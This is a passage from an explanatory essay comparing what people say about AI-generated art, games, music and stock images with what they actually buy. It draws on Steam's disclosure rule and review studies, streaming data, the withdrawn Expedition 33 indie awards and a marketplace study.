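In a survey of 2,244 American adults by the polling firm Morning Consult and the University of Miami's Frost School of Music, only just over half were willing to listen to AI music, even from their favourite artist, according to Malay Mail (2025). This question differs from Pew's, because people can refuse to listen to AI music in general and still enjoy a particular AI song they happen to hear. Ray (2026), in *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, reports that most Americans view AI in adverts negatively but are more accepting when it supports creativity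 than when it replaces people's images and voices.

Micalizzi's 2026 Italian study, *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*, combined a representative survey, long interviews, and an exercise in which participants judged sounds and pictures made by people and by AI. Participants often found the AI works technically good and aesthetically convincing, but rarely regarded them as fully creative or as the work of an author. Micalizzi also found that people tend to settle their ethical doubts by getting used to the tools, and seldom by rejecting them on principle. If so, a poll about principles will overstate how many people avoid AI work in practice.

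### Steam's disclosure rule

Video games offer the best evidence of what people do, because Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, labels games that use AI and publishes players' reviews. Since January 2024, Steam's owner, Valve, has required developers to say whether they used generative AI and to describe how, and buyers can read that description on the game's page. The disclosure form separates content the AI made in advance, such as a character's portrait, from content it makes during play, such as a conversation with that character.

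Many developers complained that the label attracted bad reviews however little AI they had used. Tim Sweeney, head of Valve's rival Epic Games, argued that such labels "make no sense" because AI will soon be part of nearly all game production. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) reports that Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026 to AI content that reaches players. Studios must disclose AI-generated background music, for example, but not their programmers' use of coding assistants.

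The labels are reliable only if developers are honest. An analysis of 584 disclosures, which Bazzaz and Cooper cite, found that some were a single vague phrase and others a detailed explanation. A game may therefore contain a lot of AI work without a label, or have a label because of a single generated poster.

Even so, the number of games labelled as using AI on Steam grew from about 1,000 in April 2024 to 10,258 in November 2025. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) cites an estimate that these games had earned about $660 million in total. The average of roughly $64,000 per game is misleading because a few hits earn most of the money on Steam. About half of all games released there in 2025, with or without AI, earned effectively nothing. The total also includes older games whose developers added some AI content later. Still, the estimate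 shows that an AI label doesn't stop a game from selling.

### Half a million reviews

Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language reviews of games released between 2010 and 2025. About a third were of games with an AI label. The rest were of games that players had tagged "procedural generation", meaning a program builds parts of the game, such as its maps, from rules the designers wrote. Players have known this technique since the 1980s and mostly like it, because it makes a game different each time they play.

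Each review on Steam either recommends the game or doesn't. Reviewers recommended the procedural games 86.3% of the time and the AI games 68.4% of the time, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The gap depended heavily on the kind of game and how long the reviewer had played.

| Reviews included | Procedural games recommended | AI games recommended | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
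| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Finished games | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Reviewers who had played for at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |

For paid games, the gap is less than half the headline figure. Bazzaz and Cooper think players see AI in free games as a sign that the developer invested very little. Steam lets people review only games in their library, so another possibility is that people who object to AI add free AI games to criticise them, but will rarely pay for one to do so. A few heavily reviewed free games could also account for much of the difference. In the category Steam calls "free to play", AI games did slightly better than procedural ones (74.5% compared with 73.1%), so the low score for free AI games must come from other categories, such as action.

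Some players were lenient toward unfinished games because they assumed the AI pictures were placeholders until the developer could hire an artist. The result for longer play is harder to interpret. Many of the negative reviews of AI games came from people who quit within two hours, the normal time limit for a Steam refund. But people who keep playing any game are mostly those who like it, so excluding the others was bound to raise the scores.

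When Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for price, early sale and playing time together, paid games with an AI label still had 37% lower odds of being recommended. If 87% of players would recommend a procedural game, this implies that about 81% would recommend a similar AI game. They did not adjust for budget or for the developers' experience. A small team that can't afford an artist may also be unable to afford testers, and players would then mark its game down for crashing, whether or not it used AI art.

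The comparison is also weak because procedural games are not typical of human-made games. Players apply the procedural tag, so a game needs enough interested players to get it, while any obscure developer can tick the AI box. People who buy procedural games are often looking for that feature, whereas hardly anyone buys a game because its menus were made with AI.

### Do reviewers mention AI?

Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mention AI. These reviewers recommended the game just 49.5% of the time, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. Without their reviews, the recommendation rate for AI games would be:

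(68.4 − 0.047 × 49.5) / 0.953 = 69.3%

That is less than one point higher. Either most of the gap has nothing to do with AI, or AI made the games worse in ways that players noticed but didn't attribute to AI. For example, a player might complain that the voices sound flat without knowing that AI generated them.

Bazzaz, Cooper and their colleagues read 600 of the reviews that mentioned AI to find out what those players thought of it. They took 70% of them from players who did not recommend the game, because negative reviews tend to give more detail. The sample therefore shows what kinds of reasons players give, but not how common each one is.

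Many reviewers complained about quality, such as hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody had checked. They often called the results "AI slop", an insult for AI output that seems low-effort and mass-produced. One said they were not necessarily against AI in games, but that somebody had to check that the pictures made sense. After spotting a few AI pictures, some reviewers began to doubt everything else in the game, including parts that people had probably made.

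Other players had no complaint about quality. One called a game close to perfect but would not recommend it because some of the scenery used AI artwork. Another found a free game reasonably fun but gave it a thumbs down to keep AI art from becoming normal. Several said they would accept worse pictures as long as a person had made them. A thumbs down from one of these players is a protest against AI art, so a buyer who reads it as a judgment of the game's quality will be misinformed.

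The two kinds of objection were often hard to tell apart. When a reviewer wrote only "AI slop", the people sorting the reviews could not agree whether the reviewer was judging the work's quality or rejecting AI on principle.

Some reviewers liked the AI. One praised a game about storytelling in which an AI plays an arrogant king who mocks the player's dull stories. Another accepted AI that sharpened a game's original artwork, because it did not replace the artist. A few complained that developers had not used AI enough, for example to fix a bad translation. Bazzaz and Cooper conclude that players accept AI when it gives them something they want, and resent it when it only makes the game cheaper to produce. This conclusion fits the examples, but reviewers may also be more willing to forgive AI in a game they already enjoy.

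Reviewers were especially angry when a disclosure did not match the game. One developer said AI had only provided inspiration, and a player disputed this by counting the fingers in the finished pictures. Others checked archived copies of a game's page to see when the disclosure had appeared. Being caught using AI seems to do more damage than admitting it, as in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Steam's rule gives players an official statement to check.

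In an earlier experiment, Bazzaz and Cooper had people play short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without saying who or what had designed them. Players were barely better than chance at recognising the AI levels, but they rated levels as less fun and more frustrating when they believed AI had made them. As with the favourite pictures in Alexander's test, it isn't clear whether this belief made players enjoy a level less or whether enjoying it less made them think AI had made it.

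### Games with and without a label

Comparing labelled games with similar unlabelled ones should give a better idea of the label's effect. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, started with 602 games and chose the unlabelled ones from the same ten categories as the labelled ones, such as strategy and simulation. They then searched the negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI, including "ChatGPT", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy". To have enough text for each game, they kept only games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 labelled games and 19 unlabelled ones.

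The rate of such words was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. The 95% interval for this 5.1-point difference runs from −3.0 to +12.9, so the real difference could be zero. The gap was wider for the share of negative reviews with at least one of the words (24.3% compared with 14.4%), but no interval is reported for that figure.

The high rate for unlabelled games shows how hard this is to measure. Some of those reviewers may have suspected hidden AI use, but players called games lazy long before AI could generate images. Words such as "slop", "soulless" and "stolen" were more typical of negative reviews of labelled games, while "trash", "garbage" and "cheap" were more typical of those of unlabelled games. Players who already dislike a game may therefore use the label to explain its faults, without the label making many more players dislike it.

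Madanamootoo and Alla compared the share of positive reviews for games on Steam. The median was 85.9% for the 86 games from 2024 or later labelled as using AI, which Steam would call "Very Positive", and 97.8% for the 54 unlabelled games. The gap of 11.9 points is far too large to be chance, and it remained when they compared only games priced between $2 and $25.

The gap still can't be attributed to disclosure, because the unlabelled games were unusually well reviewed. Every one had at least 80% positive reviews, and most had over 95%. A random selection of Steam games would include some that players disliked. The labelled games were ordinary, so they would probably have scored lower than this group even without the label.

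Older games provide further evidence against the disclosure explanation. Madanamootoo and Alla also looked at 71 games that came out before the rule existed and were given an AI label later by their developers. The median for these games was 84.6%, slightly lower than for the newer labelled games. Players had presumably written many of the reviews before the label was added, so something else must explain much of these games' 13.2-point gap from the unlabelled group.

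Madanamootoo and Alla acknowledge all this, and describe the 11.9 points as an upper limit on any real effect. The real effect could still be larger, because some developers in the unlabelled group may have used AI without saying so, which would make the measured gap too small. Their data source also had no record of many small or recent games, and matched only 86 of the 200 labelled games they looked up. Madanamootoo is a co-founder of a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers, so he has an interest in finding that players accept AI games, although he and Alla also report results that count against their argument.

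The two studies do not confirm each other, because Madanamootoo and Alla took their groups of games from the data that Wiesinger and colleagues published. If the unlabelled games are unusually popular, both studies have this problem. Their popularity may also explain why so few unlabelled games had the 30 negative reviews that Wiesinger and colleagues required.

None of the three studies measures avoidance directly. A person who sees the label and leaves the page doesn't write a review. If the strongest opponents of AI stay away, the remaining reviewers will be more tolerant than players in general, and the reviews will make AI games look more acceptable to players than they are. Valve could measure avoidance by comparing how many visitors buy a game before and after a label appears on its page, but it has not published such figures.

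### The awards that Expedition 33 lost

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game released in April 2025 by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, won Game of the Year at The Game Awards that December. A week later the Indie Game Awards, a smaller event for independent developers, also named it Game of the Year and best debut, but the organisers withdrew both prizes after two days.

The Indie Game Awards, which did not allow generative AI, disqualified Sandfall's game over a few AI-generated textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game. Sandfall had used them as placeholders and replaced those left in the released game within days. During the selection, the studio had told the organisers that it had not used generative AI. The organisers still praised the game when they disqualified it, and gave its prizes to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

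The organisers were judging whether the game was eligible, and their decision didn't change its quality. Most players who bought the game never saw the textures, and those who did evidently didn't notice or mind them.

The case is less clear evidence of how people feel about small amounts of AI. Sandfall had both broken a rule and given a wrong answer to the organisers, who might have been more forgiving if the studio had mentioned the placeholders at the start. The jury also never had to decide how much the textures mattered, because the rule made no exception for small uses. Under Steam's narrower rule, a studio that replaces every placeholder before release has nothing to disclose.

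### Music that few people hear

Almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 involved AI, according to Euronews' *Исследование* (2026). That figure includes both AI-assisted music and songs generated entirely by AI. The streaming service Deezer, which counts only fully AI-generated tracks, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 of them a day, or more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams.

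Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners who don't play AI music there may not have come across it, rather than having heard it and rejected it. If 1,000 people would enjoy a human song and an AI song equally, but 900 of them would only find either song through a recommendation, the human song could reach all 1,000 people and the AI song only 100.

Fraud distorts the figures in the other direction. Some people upload thousands of AI tracks and then use bots to play them, because streaming services pay for each play. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same was true in 2026, and AI tracks had 2% of all streams, the share from real listeners would be:

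2% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3%

The calculation is rough because it combines figures from two years and uses the highest estimate of fraud, but it shows that the 1 to 3% could greatly overstate real listening. The lack of recommendations also means that the figure understates how much people would listen if they had the chance.

Comparing uploads with streams is also unfair to new music of any kind. People spend much of their listening time on songs that are years old, and most new songs by unknown musicians get hardly any plays. A better test would compare AI tracks with songs uploaded on the same day by unknown human musicians, with both recommended equally often. Deezer has also introduced a filter that lets users exclude AI music. The share of users who turn it on would measure avoidance more directly than the share of streams.

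Some AI acts have attracted many listeners. In the summer of 2025, a rock band called The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on the streaming service Spotify. Its songs had spread through playlists, and its profile presented four musicians with names and instruments. After journalists and listeners questioned whether the band existed, the profile changed to describe it as a synthetic music project. Most of the early listeners didn't know the band was AI, so that can't have affected their choice to listen. Some of the later listeners were probably just curious, and Spotify counts anyone who plays a single song in a month as a monthly listener.

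Xania Monet is better evidence that people will knowingly listen to AI music. She is a fictional singer created by Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who writes the lyrics and turns them into songs with the music generator Suno. In autumn 2025, Monet's song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B downloads chart. Few people still pay for downloads, so a song can top that chart with modest sales. But the song later got enough radio play to enter another Billboard chart, and by then Jones's use of AI had been in the news for weeks.

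Jones's songs are made with AI help, but their lyrics draw on a person's life. Dillion and colleagues would expect listeners to find them more authentic than The Velvet Sundown's songs, because a person is behind the words even if nobody sang them. A success like hers doesn't show that listeners would be equally happy with a song AI wrote from a one-line prompt.

### Pictures for sale

The clearest evidence about purchases comes from an online marketplace that sells images, mostly for adverts, websites and presentations. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a 2025 paper, the economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied what happened after the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images on sale grew quickly. Customers bought more images in total, but sellers who worked without AI lost business to the newcomers, and fewer remained active.

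The increase in total sales suggests that buyers were willing to pay for AI pictures, and that customers found pictures they wanted and could not get before. For example, someone who needs a picture of a heron in a business suit may have searched without success in the past, and now has several to choose from.

The result could occur even if buyers don't prefer AI pictures to human ones. Suppose a customer used to find ten pictures that suited her article, all made by people, and picked one at random. If sellers add 30 AI pictures that suit it equally well and she still picks at random, she will choose an AI picture three times out of four, and the human sellers will lose three quarters of her purchases.

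We would also expect the least resistance to AI in the market for stock images. Messer found that using AI lowered ratings of stock images less than ratings of pictures meant as art, and customers usually want a stock image to illustrate a point without drawing attention to itself. A collector who buys a painting partly for the artist's story may behave very differently. We can therefore learn much more from the marketplace study about illustrators' incomes than about galleries.

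### Why answers and purchases differ

In a Pew survey, about half of Americans said they would like a painting less if AI had made it, yet people buy AI games, songs and pictures. One explanation is that many buyers don't know AI was used. Listeners are poor at recognising AI music, albums don't list the tools used to make them, and a person who buys a game during a sale may never scroll down to the developer's statement about AI. Pew's question, by contrast, specified that AI had made the painting.

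Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who looks can see Steam's label, and Jones's songs sold after the news about her. Some people know that AI was used and don't care at the time. A player who wants to relax after work mainly wants the game to be fun, and a designer with a deadline needs a heron that fits the page. Both might sincerely tell a pollster that they prefer human art and still choose work made with AI.

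Another possibility is that the people who object and the people who buy are different people, so nobody is being inconsistent. In Pew's survey, 48% said that learning about the AI would not change their view of the painting. A seller can do well with half the population, especially if AI has made each picture cheaper to produce. The 24% of adults who use chatbots to make images or videos could all come from the half who don't mind. Age alone probably doesn't divide the two groups, since young adults are the most hostile and presumably also play and stream more than pensioners do.

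Clearer labels could help distinguish between these explanations. If buyers don't know a game was made with AI, a large label next to the price should reduce sales. If they don't care, or if the objectors have already left, it should make little difference. A shop could test this by showing the large label to a random half of its visitors and comparing purchases and refund requests between the two halves. If it also asked some of them Pew's question a few weeks earlier, it could see whether the people who said they would mind were the ones who stopped buying.
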